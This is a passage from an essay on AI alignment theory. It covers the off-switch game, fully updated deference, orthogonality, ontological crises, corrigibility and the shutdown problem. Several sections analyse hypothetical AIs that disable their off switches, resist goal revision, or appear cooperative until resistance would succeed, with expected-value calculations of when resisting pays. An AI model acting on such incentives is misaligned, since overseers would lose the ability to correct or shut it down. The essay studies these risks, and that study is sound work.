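Iashvili (2024), in *Beyond Competence*, makes a related but milder argument. He expects an AI that really comprehends and reflects on itself to question its own motives, so that it might talk itself out of doing harm, or give people time to dissuade it or shut it down. He prefers a hesitant "Hamlet-AI" to an efficient "Eichmann-AI". Iashvili admits that comprehending humans misbehave too, and he makes an exception for an AI that someone deliberately gives psychopathic traits. This exception weakens his argument considerably, because if an AI can comprehend and still lack the motive to restrain itself, then comprehension does not supply that motive.

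### The off-switch game

An AI's makers could design it to treat its goal as uncertain, as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and several colleagues proposed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. When considering an action, the robot can go ahead at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

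Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is and allows the action only if it is good for her.

| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best to wait, because the human will allow the action only if it is good for her and will otherwise stop it, preventing a loss of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait by how much better waiting is than the next best choice. They prove that, with a rational human, this incentive equals the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected loss avoided in the bad cases (0.4 × 20 = 8), so here it is 6. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever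 the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the human knowing something useful. If she tossed a coin to decide, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. If she gave the wrong answer in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting would be worth 6 − 14*e*, so the robot would wait as long as *e* was below about 0.43. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which the human makes more mistakes when less is at stake. They also give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

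The robot in the paper responds to protest as Loosemore thinks an AI should. When the human reaches for the off switch, the robot takes this as evidence that it was wrong about her utility. Its knowledge of her wishes guides what it does only because its goal already refers to them. The paper assumes that the robot has such a goal "by design" and works out what follows. It therefore helps show that developers could get an AI to act on what people want, but not that this would be easy.

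### Fully updated deference

The robot has less reason to wait as it learns. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the action being worth +10, acting at once is worth 30*p* − 20, and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 10*p*. If she gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 10.5*p* − 1.

| *p* | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human wrong 5% of the time |
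|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the human never errs, the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 1. If she is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the robot does better to bypass her once *p* exceeds about 0.974. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, for a robot certain of her preferences, waiting is the best choice only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot has to estimate the human's utilities from what she communicates about her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper advises against building AI systems with machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

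A robot's certainty is dangerous only if the robot is wrong. If the action really is worth +10, a human who stops it by mistake only hurts herself. But an AI that defers to people only to learn from them has no reason to defer once it has learned all it expects to, even if it is wrong. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the institute's dispute with Russell's research group, gives the example of an AI programmed to pursue people's preferences instead of its own. The AI announces that it will cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It isn't sure what that colour is, so it has a reason to study people and perhaps to wait for their opinion. But if every hypothesis it considers about human preferences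 includes paperclips, it can only conclude from people's horror that it chose the wrong colour.

An AI might also avoid the off switch while it is still uncertain, because it expects to learn more later. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, study the human until it knew whether the action was good for her, and then act only if it was. That plan would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which equals the value of waiting for a human who never errs and exceeds the 5.3 from waiting for one who is wrong 5 per cent of the time. So a robot has some reason to stay switched on now if it expects to become a better judge than she is.

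Some defenders of Russell's approach respond to this criticism that if an AI has correctly worked out what people want, it makes no sense to demand that it keep obeying people who are mistaken about what they want. This is a good answer as long as the AI started with the right assumptions about which preferences people might have and how their behaviour reveals them. Programmers have to choose those assumptions, and choosing them well is much of the alignment problem. The AI's uncertainty lets people correct only the errors that its own hypotheses allow for.

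An AI may also have reason to defer to someone even when it knows exactly what that person values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human may have crucial information that the robot lacks. A robot driver could know that its passenger wants above all to arrive on time, but not know that the bridge ahead has collapsed. This is a sound reason to keep off switches on today's machines, but it becomes less important as an AI comes to know more than people about nearly everything.

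### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Some of them also believe that anyone who truly sees what is right has a motive to do it. If both beliefs are correct, a superintelligence might become good simply by understanding ethics, whatever goal its makers gave it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon trace the idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that more rational beings have better moral insight and are better motivated to act on it. David Hume argued instead that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire.

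Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so an intelligent system won't necessarily have good goals. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the means to an end. A weak chess computer and a strong one both try to win, so this skill can vary while the goal stays fixed. Hume's view that beliefs alone don't motivate action would support the thesis, but Bostrom wrote that the thesis doesn't depend on it and allows that beliefs may sometimes motivate.

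The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and some critics think people draw too much from it. Yudkowsky once listed his reasons for worrying about AI, beginning with the thesis and the claim that AIs are not automatically nice. The economist Bryan Caplan agreed that they aren't, but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice. He thought the argument needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which he found plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that people defend the bare possibility and then write as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. These criticisms are fair when an argument stops at the thesis, but the possibility is enough to refute the claim that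 an AI that knows what people want must act on it.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They reconstruct the case from two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. To escape human control, the AI would need general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it. The orthogonality thesis, however, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal it is given. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

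Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess against a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. They then imagine a superintelligent program that plays Go. Believers in AI risk suppose that it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or even that killing everyone would improve its chances, but that it never considers whether some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit arbitrary, since a program that can think beyond the board about means ought to be able to think about ends too.

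In a reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but asks what standard it would use. Like a seed AI considering a change to its own code, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would judge a new goal by its current one, and would almost always keep the current one. It might make an exception if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched goals, and offered it 10^17 paperclips if it did. It would then switch because doing so would result in more paperclips.

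Häggström also answers the objection that there are thoughts the Go program never has. The program can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means winning at Go, the claim that it does is false, and a superintelligence should be good at avoiding false conclusions. If "utility" means the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the program may well agree that killing everyone would reduce it and still not care.

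Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals and change them. Häggström attributes this to human confusion about our final goals. A simpler explanation is that people want many things and revise one desire in light of others. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand would still get hungry and lonely, and might come to see the counting as a waste of a life. An AI with a single precise goal has no other desires that could give it a reason to revise that goal. An AI with a mixture of goals might well reconsider some of them, but it would not necessarily end up with goals people would welcome.

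A moral realist can reply that reflection need not rely on the AI's existing desires, because there is an objective standard to discover. Häggström points out that this hope requires three controversial claims: moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He admits that if all three are true, most of his own argument fails. He had said that an AI that gave up paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its final goal, and he concedes that this assumes such goals can be stable, which the realist denies. He doubts that all three claims hold but gives them some probability, and concludes that this reduces the risk without removing it.

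Even if the realist is right, an AI that does what is right may not do what people want. Bostrom considered the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that we should maximise the balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence acting on this would have reason to convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best design for that, so it would replace us. Müller and Cannon don't advocate human extinction, but they accept that it might turn out to be ethically best, and say that in that case we should probably not call it a risk. But the programmers would not have intended it, so even a morally perfect AI would not support premise 4.

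Häggström also describes a possibility between the two extremes, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. If an AI's goal changes as it reflects, we can picture it moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could settle almost anywhere, while the realist hopes that it always settles in the same place. There might instead be a limited number of places where it can settle, some good for people and some terrible. The AI's makers would then not need to give it exactly the right goal at the start, but they would need to know which starting goals lead to a good one.

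## Why an early-stage AI may lack the concepts its goals need

Defenders of alignment work object to the second half of premise 4, that an AI's makers could simply program it to do what they mean, even if it won't act on its knowledge of people unprompted. They answer that the makers have to put the goal into the seed, before the AI can understand it. The superintelligence that the seed may become much later could understand the goal, but by then it may no longer let anyone change it.

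### Telling a seed to do what we mean

If programmers learned how a machine can work out what a speaker means by any sentence, they could build that ability into the seed AI, tell it to satisfy people's preferences, and wait for it to become intelligent enough to find out what those are. This looks like less work than listing human values by hand or programming the seed to work out preferences directly. Defenders of alignment work have raised seven objections to this approach.

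Four of them concern how hard it is to make a program understand meaning. Brains may encode different kinds of content in different ways, in which case "meaning" covers many separate problems. Understanding meaning may also require understanding preferences, since a program can't tell what Anna means by "a nice evening" until it knows what she likes. Even if the two problems are separate, meaning may be the harder one, because language evolved recently and may vary more from person to person than values do. Even if meaning is the easier one, it may still be very hard, because no short list of conditions captures what an ordinary sentence means.

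These four objections have held up poorly. They rest on the assumption that somebody has to produce a theory of meaning and then program it. Developers of language models instead trained networks on text, and the networks became good at following ordinary instructions. Still, the conclusion of the objections was only that meaning might be hard and wasn't obviously a better target than values.

Understanding an instruction also doesn't settle how to carry it out. A driver whose passenger wants to reach the airport as fast as possible has to decide whether to run red lights, and whether to mention that the airline has cancelled the flight. A good driver decides by thinking about what the passenger wants overall. A system that doesn't already care what people want overall may carry out an instruction in a way nobody would like, however well it understands the words.

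The two remaining objections are about time, and they are stronger. Programmers can't get a seed AI started by telling it to understand them, because it may not yet be able to understand that instruction. It would be like telling a newborn baby, in English, to learn English. Babies do learn English, but only because they are born with brains that pick up language, and the programmers have to give the seed an equivalent ability. They also have to supply whatever will make the seed act on the meanings it learns.

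A superintelligence also can't advise on the code it grows from. Suppose a team writes a seed in March, and it becomes superintelligent in December. It could then say exactly which lines of code would have made it care about people, but the team needs to know that in March. If the March code gives it no reason to become friendly, learning how to become friendly won't give it one. The team might instruct the seed to replace its goals with friendly ones once it understands friendliness. But the seed needs some way to recognise friendliness, so the team has to write down the signs of it in March, using only what they understand at that point. If one of the signs is slightly wrong, the superintelligence may adopt the wrong goals.

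This rules out using a system's future abilities to design that system. People could still ask a moderately capable AI to help design the next one, but they would have to trust its advice. The team could also change the goal in July, if the system understands enough by then and still lets them.

### The order of events

If the makers of a seed AI set its goal early, they have to express it in whatever crude concepts the AI has, but if they wait for it to develop better ones, it may by then be able to stop them from setting the goal. They can't leave it without any goal in the meantime, because a system that improves itself needs some standard of improvement.

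Three moments matter: when the makers fix the goal, when the system's concepts suffice to represent human values, and when it can resist revision.

| Order of events | What the makers can do |
|---|---|
| Goal, concepts, resistance | Replace the crude goal with a better one once the concepts arrive, if they act before the system can resist |
| Goal, resistance, concepts | Very little; the system comes to understand the better goal but keeps the crude one |
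| Concepts, goal, resistance | State the goal in the system's own concepts from the start |

Waiting works only if the AI develops adequate concepts before it can resist revision, and the operators revise its goal in between. How long they have depends on how fast the AI improves itself. Suppose, for illustration, that its ability doubles at a steady rate and that resisting revision takes eight times as much ability as representing human values. The operators then have three doublings in which to notice that the AI has the concepts, test them and install a better goal. That is three years if each doubling takes a year, but three days if each takes a day. In the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky thought most likely in 2001, the time might run out before anyone noticed that the AI had the concepts.

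A real system has many abilities, and they could develop in a bad order. A system that is only slightly better at programming than its makers can use each improvement to make further ones. Its values may not improve in this way. If a system with half-good values edits them, it may be as likely to end up 40 per cent good as 60 per cent.

However, a system that could resist people only by deceiving them would probably acquire adequate concepts before it was able to resist, though one that could copy itself onto computers elsewhere might not. Operators therefore have partial control over the order, because they decide what the system can access while it is learning.

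### Why a system would resist

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues use an analogy to explain why they expect an AI to resist changes to its goals. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people, so he would probably refuse a pill that he knows would make him want to kill. They argue that most utility functions should be stable for the same reason, provided the AI can correctly predict the results of modifying itself.

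A system with a mistaken goal can have a very strong incentive to resist having it changed. Suppose a system wants as much diamond as possible. It expects to make 1,000 tons if it keeps this goal, and 10 tons if its operators replace it with human values, since people want a little diamond. If resisting succeeds with probability *s*, and failure means the system makes no diamond, it expects 1,000*s* tons from resisting. It therefore prefers to resist whenever *s* is above 0.01.

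The AI would do even better if it looked cooperative until *s* was high, like Bostrom's AI with the electrodes. The operators might then see no change in its behaviour when it became able to resist.

A system that can't foresee the effects of a new goal can't object to the goal because of them, so the early period is the safest time for corrections. A system with a mixture of goals may welcome some changes, just as people ask a doctor to help them stop craving cigarettes because the craving conflicts with their wish to be healthy.

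### Diamonds in the wrong physics

A goal can also diverge from what its designers meant when nobody is trying to change it. Arbital, a reference site on alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives an example in *Ontology identification problem*. An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. The example AI's goal is to make diamond, which is much easier to define than happiness. Diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds with four other carbon atoms.

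Programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them might teach this physics to a seed AI. In its world model, each atom is an indivisible object with a number for its type, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The programmers write a utility function that counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. At this stage, the function picks out the carbon atoms they want. Then the AI discovers nuclear physics, and its best description of the world no longer contains type-6 objects, only smaller particles.

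A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would count those. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has proposed a formula for it. Suppose an agent without this step has unlimited computing power but can consider only hypotheses in which atoms are indivisible. Its simplest explanation for the results of quantum experiments would be that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer.

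An agent that believed in quantum physics but kept its old utility function would behave in the same way. Let *p* be the probability it still gives to a universe with indivisible carbon atoms, and D(*a*) the amount of diamond it expects there if it takes action *a*. Every other universe has no type-6 objects and scores 0:

EU(*a*) = *p* × D(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0

Even if *p* is one in a billion, only D(*a*) can make one action better than another. A factory that produced a million tons of what we call diamond would add nothing to the score unless it led to more diamond in that very unlikely universe.

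This agent is unrealistic. A practical system would describe the world at several levels, representing wings when it designs aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry. According to Arbital, such a system would probably run into the problem even sooner, because it would only have to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which could happen long before it discovered new physics. The old utility function might then still count objects in a part of the model that the system no longer used.

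Rebinding can also require a decision about values. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original definition doesn't settle whether it counts. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. For a goal that refers to "people", the similar question of how much a chimpanzee matters is much harder to settle by definition. The AI could ask its programmers, but it can't find them if its definition of a programmer also refers to type-6 objects.

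### Translating a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model of the world in which its old goal may not be well defined. He attempts to translate the old goal into the new model automatically, which would avoid the need to ask what the goal means there.

He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, an action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. To translate the goal, he looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

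To find φ, de Blanc adds a second function that translates in the other direction, and chooses the pair that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also agree about sensor readings. He measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of functions with the smallest total divergence.

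His worked example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between them. It then learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten computer runs, φ matched the squares as follows:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
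|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The old utility function gives 1 to the old square 4 and 0 to the rest. After translation, the new square 5 scores 1 and the others score 0, so the agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The method works less well if we change the goal to standing on square 3. The new square 4 then scores 1 and the new square 3 only about 0.5, so the agent goes to square 4. This is correct if the programmers meant "one step from the right-hand end" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left". Neither model contains information about which they meant.

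De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. It assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, which is unlikely for a system that improves itself. The method also searches only for translations that preserve predictions. A painting and a perfect forgery look and behave alike on the wall, so a translation might merge them even though the owner cares which one she has.

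An agent could avoid ontological crises if its goal referred only to its sensor readings, which don't depend on its model. Animals find food similarly, using taste and smell instead of a theory of chemistry. De Blanc finds such a goal unsatisfactory for an AI because the readings are only a proxy for what people want to happen in the world, and the AI may manipulate them, as people manipulate their own sense of taste with artificial sweeteners.

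Humans seem to handle changes of ontology fairly well. People still want to drink water after learning that it consists of molecules, although some feel anguish at the thought that their friends are only collections of atoms. De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their values. Human success shows that a mind can reinterpret its values without a formula, but not that any particular AI will do it as people would.

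### Temporary goals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed "motivational scaffolding", in which developers give the seed AI a fairly simple interim goal that they know how to specify. Once the AI has developed better concepts, they replace this goal with the one they want it to have.

An interim goal is a final goal for as long as the AI has it, so the AI has the usual reason to protect it. Bostrom suggested limiting the AI's powers until the goal has been replaced. The makers might also hold back its skill at strategy and scheming while its other abilities grow, or choose interim goals that include being open with the programmers and letting them change its goals. These measures are meant to lengthen the time between when the AI has adequate concepts and when it resists having its goal replaced.

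It isn't clear that developers could hold back just one skill, because an AI that learns what people want also learns a good deal about how to manipulate them. Bostrom acknowledged that the AI might become too powerful while it still had the interim goal. He also pointed out that installing the right goal in a human-level AI need not be much easier than in a more primitive one. Better concepts help only if the developers can find them inside the system and connect the new goal to them.

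### Pointing at what people would want

The makers could instead give the seed a goal that refers to the right answer without containing it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition.

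Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to humanity. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had matured further together. It then acts where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to be cautious when people's wishes were unpredictable or contradicted each other, or when people today would find the result hard to understand. He also wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

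One advantage of a goal that refers to what people would want on reflection is that an AI can preserve it without permanently fixing its makers' values. Yudkowsky and colleagues observe that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. An AI with the reflective goal could drop its support for slavery without changing its final goal.

The proposal still has the problem of timing. A seed needs some concept of a person, a wish and "knowing more" before it can extrapolate anything, and a label won't provide these. Yudkowsky joked that a process could imagine Fred as a potted plant, decode the waving of his leaves, and still be named a "volition-extrapolating dynamic". He thought it was hopeless to write the extrapolation as an ordinary program, and that people would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent. So this AI also has to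 acquire good concepts before it becomes able to resist correction.

### Accepting correction while learning

Yudkowsky added a rule for a young AI. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem open instead of guessing, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

A rule like this requires much simpler concepts than human values do. A seed that can't represent happiness may still be able to represent a button. Its makers could try to make it willing to accept correction from the start, and leave most of its other goals until later. If that willingness lasted, the system's ability to resist would matter much less, because it would not want to resist.

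In the off-switch game, the robot is willing to accept correction because it is uncertain about what people want, but this incentive can disappear as it learns. Another idea is to add a bonus to the AI's utility for accepting correction. The diamond-making AI expects 1,000 tons of diamond if it keeps its goal and 10 if it accepts a new one. If the bonus is worth less than 990 tons, the AI still has a reason to prevent correction, and if it is worth more, the AI has a reason to provoke correction, perhaps by misbehaving.

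If the bonus is exactly 990, the AI is indifferent. It won't fight its operators, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, or to build one into its successor. The right bonus also changes whenever the AI revises its estimate of how much diamond it can make. The general task is to build an AI that lets people shut it down even though this interferes with its goals. Arbital calls this the shutdown problem.

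Accepting correction is still the most promising of these proposals for an early system, because its makers can state it simply. The AI needs to keep accepting correction only until it has developed better concepts and its operators have used them to correct its goals. But an AI that redesigns itself may change its concept of a button or an operator, just as it changed its concept of carbon.

### Goals that nobody writes by hand

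Critics object that the reply assumes a hand-written utility function. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares listing human values from memory to drawing a face from memory. A programmer may leave out boredom, just as a child may leave out the nose. A neural network trained on photographs of faces almost never makes that kind of mistake, though it does make smaller ones. Grace suggests that value systems close to ours might still lead to a very good world.

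In a trained network, concepts and goals develop together, so there may be no single moment when the developers fix the goal. They can keep correcting the system during training as its concepts improve. This is an advantage over writing the goal once at the start, but it also makes it harder to tell when the goal has become difficult to change.

Some critics go further and expect an AI to learn ethics as a child does, from what people teach it. A common reply is that even a learner with no values has some process for acquiring them, and somebody has to choose that process. A child may stop pulling a friend's hair when the friend says it hurts, but an AI won't necessarily treat that as a reason to stop, or return kindness with kindness. The critics are right that nobody has to write down every value, but developers still need a learning process that responds to people in the right way.

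The other assumption is that the seed AI develops apart from human culture, as in the case the cautious engineer of 2001 planned for. Language models learn from human writing first, so they may have useful concepts of human values before anyone tries to fix their goals. This is the most favourable order in the table.

Soares has conceded that one possible support for the argument fails for language models. This was the idea that humanity would be completely foreign to a mathematically simple seed AI that had grown up with very little exposure to people. But he didn't particularly recall anyone relying on that idea. He remembered people arguing that an AI could learn what it needed to know about human values by reading Wikipedia and observing some humans, and that the hard part was making it care.

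His concession doesn't cover every kind of AI. In a reply that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that he would now talk about "capability gain" in general, with recursive self-improvement as only one part of it. He mentioned that Go programs had recently become much better very quickly without anything he would call a seed AI. A program that learns Go only by playing against itself can become far better than any human without encountering a human concept. If a system became generally capable in a similar way, its makers would still have to give it goals before it knew much about people.

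## Is the seed AI picture anthropomorphic?

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something without evidence that it has them. Defenders of the seed AI scenario say that people who expect a capable AI to be sensible are anthropomorphizing it. Critics say the defenders do this themselves when they imagine the AI as something like a lonely, power-hungry person.

To show that a claim about AI is anthropomorphic, a critic has to show that its only support is that people are like that. It isn't enough that people or animals share the trait. Birds and aeroplanes both have wings because wings provide lift, but it would be a mistake to expect an aeroplane to build a nest just because birds do.

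### The sensible reader inside the machine

Yudkowsky blamed anthropomorphism on our instincts for dealing with other minds. Humans were the only intelligent beings our ancestors met, so these instincts work well for people, and we apply them to everything else. His main example in 2001 was a punch in the nose. A person who gets punched will punch back, or has to make an effort not to. A very young AI might conclude only that it shouldn't stand there next time. A slightly older one, knowing that people usually have reasons for what they do, might ask whether it should punch itself now and then.

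To work out from scratch that it should hit back, the AI would need to realise that the attacker meant to damage it, that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back, and that hitting back might therefore prevent later attacks. People skip this reasoning because they inherit the reflex. The AI may not even see that it is the target. If someone who hates a traffic-control AI removes a gigabyte of its memory, the AI can tell that it will now predict congestion less well, but it has no built-in reason to think the attack was on itself rather than on the memory or the traffic.

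An AI could lack common sense about instructions in the same way. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic AI whose only goal is to get people places on time, and which starts running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It does this because the thought that running over pedestrians is bad has never occurred to it, not because it has weighed lives against traffic and chosen traffic.

The charge of anthropomorphism also applies to many cautionary stories about AI. Yudkowsky sorted stories of wishes that go wrong into two kinds. In "diabolic" stories, the servant resents its orders and deliberately picks a cruel reading of them. In "golemic" stories, the servant misunderstands its orders, like a golem that keeps digging until the ditch is ten miles long. Resentment is a human trait, and a superintelligence would not be so easily confused. Yudkowsky mocked film AIs that disastrously misread their mission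 but understand spoken English without help. The AI that covers the galaxy with smiley faces fits neither kind, because it bears no grudge and may know exactly what its makers meant.

Loosemore denied that the charge applies to him. He said that he asks only for logical consistency, and that one can criticize the dopamine drip without mentioning human values or morality. A contradiction would be a fault in any mind, but the AI contradicts itself only if its goal is to do what its programmers intended. People usually treat "that isn't what I meant" as a reason to stop, which may be why an AI that carries on looks illogical as well as dangerous. Loosemore also wanted any definition of intelligence to start from what seven billion people already do, and he rejected other researchers' more formal definition. An AI that put everyone on a drip might not count as intelligent by his standard, but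 that would not prevent it from doing so.

The idea of a sensible AI would be anthropomorphic if capable systems considered their makers' intentions only when their design or training gave them a reason to. Finding this concern in systems that had learned nothing from people would refute the charge, but nobody has built a generally capable system of that sort, so we can't test this directly. Yudkowsky thought a machine could have common sense. He pointed out that when we decide to cross the street, we don't worry that we'll take this to mean paving it over. He wanted to build an AI that understood its goals as easily as we understand our own wishes, and denied only that this would happen without anyone working on it.

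### One quantity that a lone mind can raise

People rank each other as more or less clever, and the seed AI scenario seems to extend that ranking past the cleverest human. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model of intelligence and notes that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) is harsher, and traces the idea that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities to race science.

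Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had described related mistakes in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She listed four fallacies: that progress on narrow tasks is a first step towards general intelligence, that what people find easy is easy for machines, that words such as "learn" and "understand" describe what programs do, and that intelligence is all in the brain. The first and fourth count against the seed AI picture. The third counts against both sides, since labelling part of a program "goal" or "understanding" does not give it a purpose or make it understand.

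François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that there is no general intelligence for a machine to increase. In his view, octopuses and humans are each good at being their own kind of animal. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky's response for MIRI, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), uses an example involving coins to counter his argument.

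Suppose we want to predict the next flip of a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes at the start that every possible bias is equally likely, gives

P(heads) = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

after *M* heads and *N* tails. Before any flips this is one half, and after eight heads and two tails it is 9/12, or 0.75. We can compare the rule with a predictor that always gives a 73 per cent chance of heads, and with a person.

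| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | Right from the first flip | Never learns | Never learns |
| Laplace's rule | Close after a couple of hundred flips | Learns this too | Settles on one third and misses the pattern |
| A person | Can learn the rough frequency | Can learn the rough frequency | Soon predicts nearly every flip |

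The theorem averages over all possible worlds, and most of those have no patterns to find. In such a world, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would be as likely as ever to land tails. In our world, the person is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed guess. Yudkowsky added that people can get around on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, and that no octopus could do so.

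This is a good answer to the theorem, and the ordering doesn't depend on comparing everything with people. But it doesn't show that all abilities improve together. *Strange Intelligence* predicts that even very capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. If so, self-improvement may be slower than the linear model suggests, because a system's weakest necessary skill can delay the rest. Uneven abilities also weaken the opposite side's case, because an AI could become a superb engineer and remain a poor judge of what people want.

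The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea that one mind could do all this improving alone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 blog posts on the question. Hanson asked readers to imagine investing in UberTool, a company that plans to use its tools to improve one another, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Few investors, he argued, would believe this plan. He thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson attributed this to the fact that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders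 and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability, which he called recursivity. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Building a better mouse didn't improve the brains of Engelbart's engineers. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI systems would build on earlier successes any more than human teams with tools do.

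Neither was arguing about human nature by this point. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when rivals can't easily copy what works. We can ask whether AI research meets these conditions, and AI companies have begun to measure how much of that research their own systems can do. The lone self-improver may turn out to be unrealistic, but for economic reasons, and calling it anthropomorphic adds little.

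### The child and the genius

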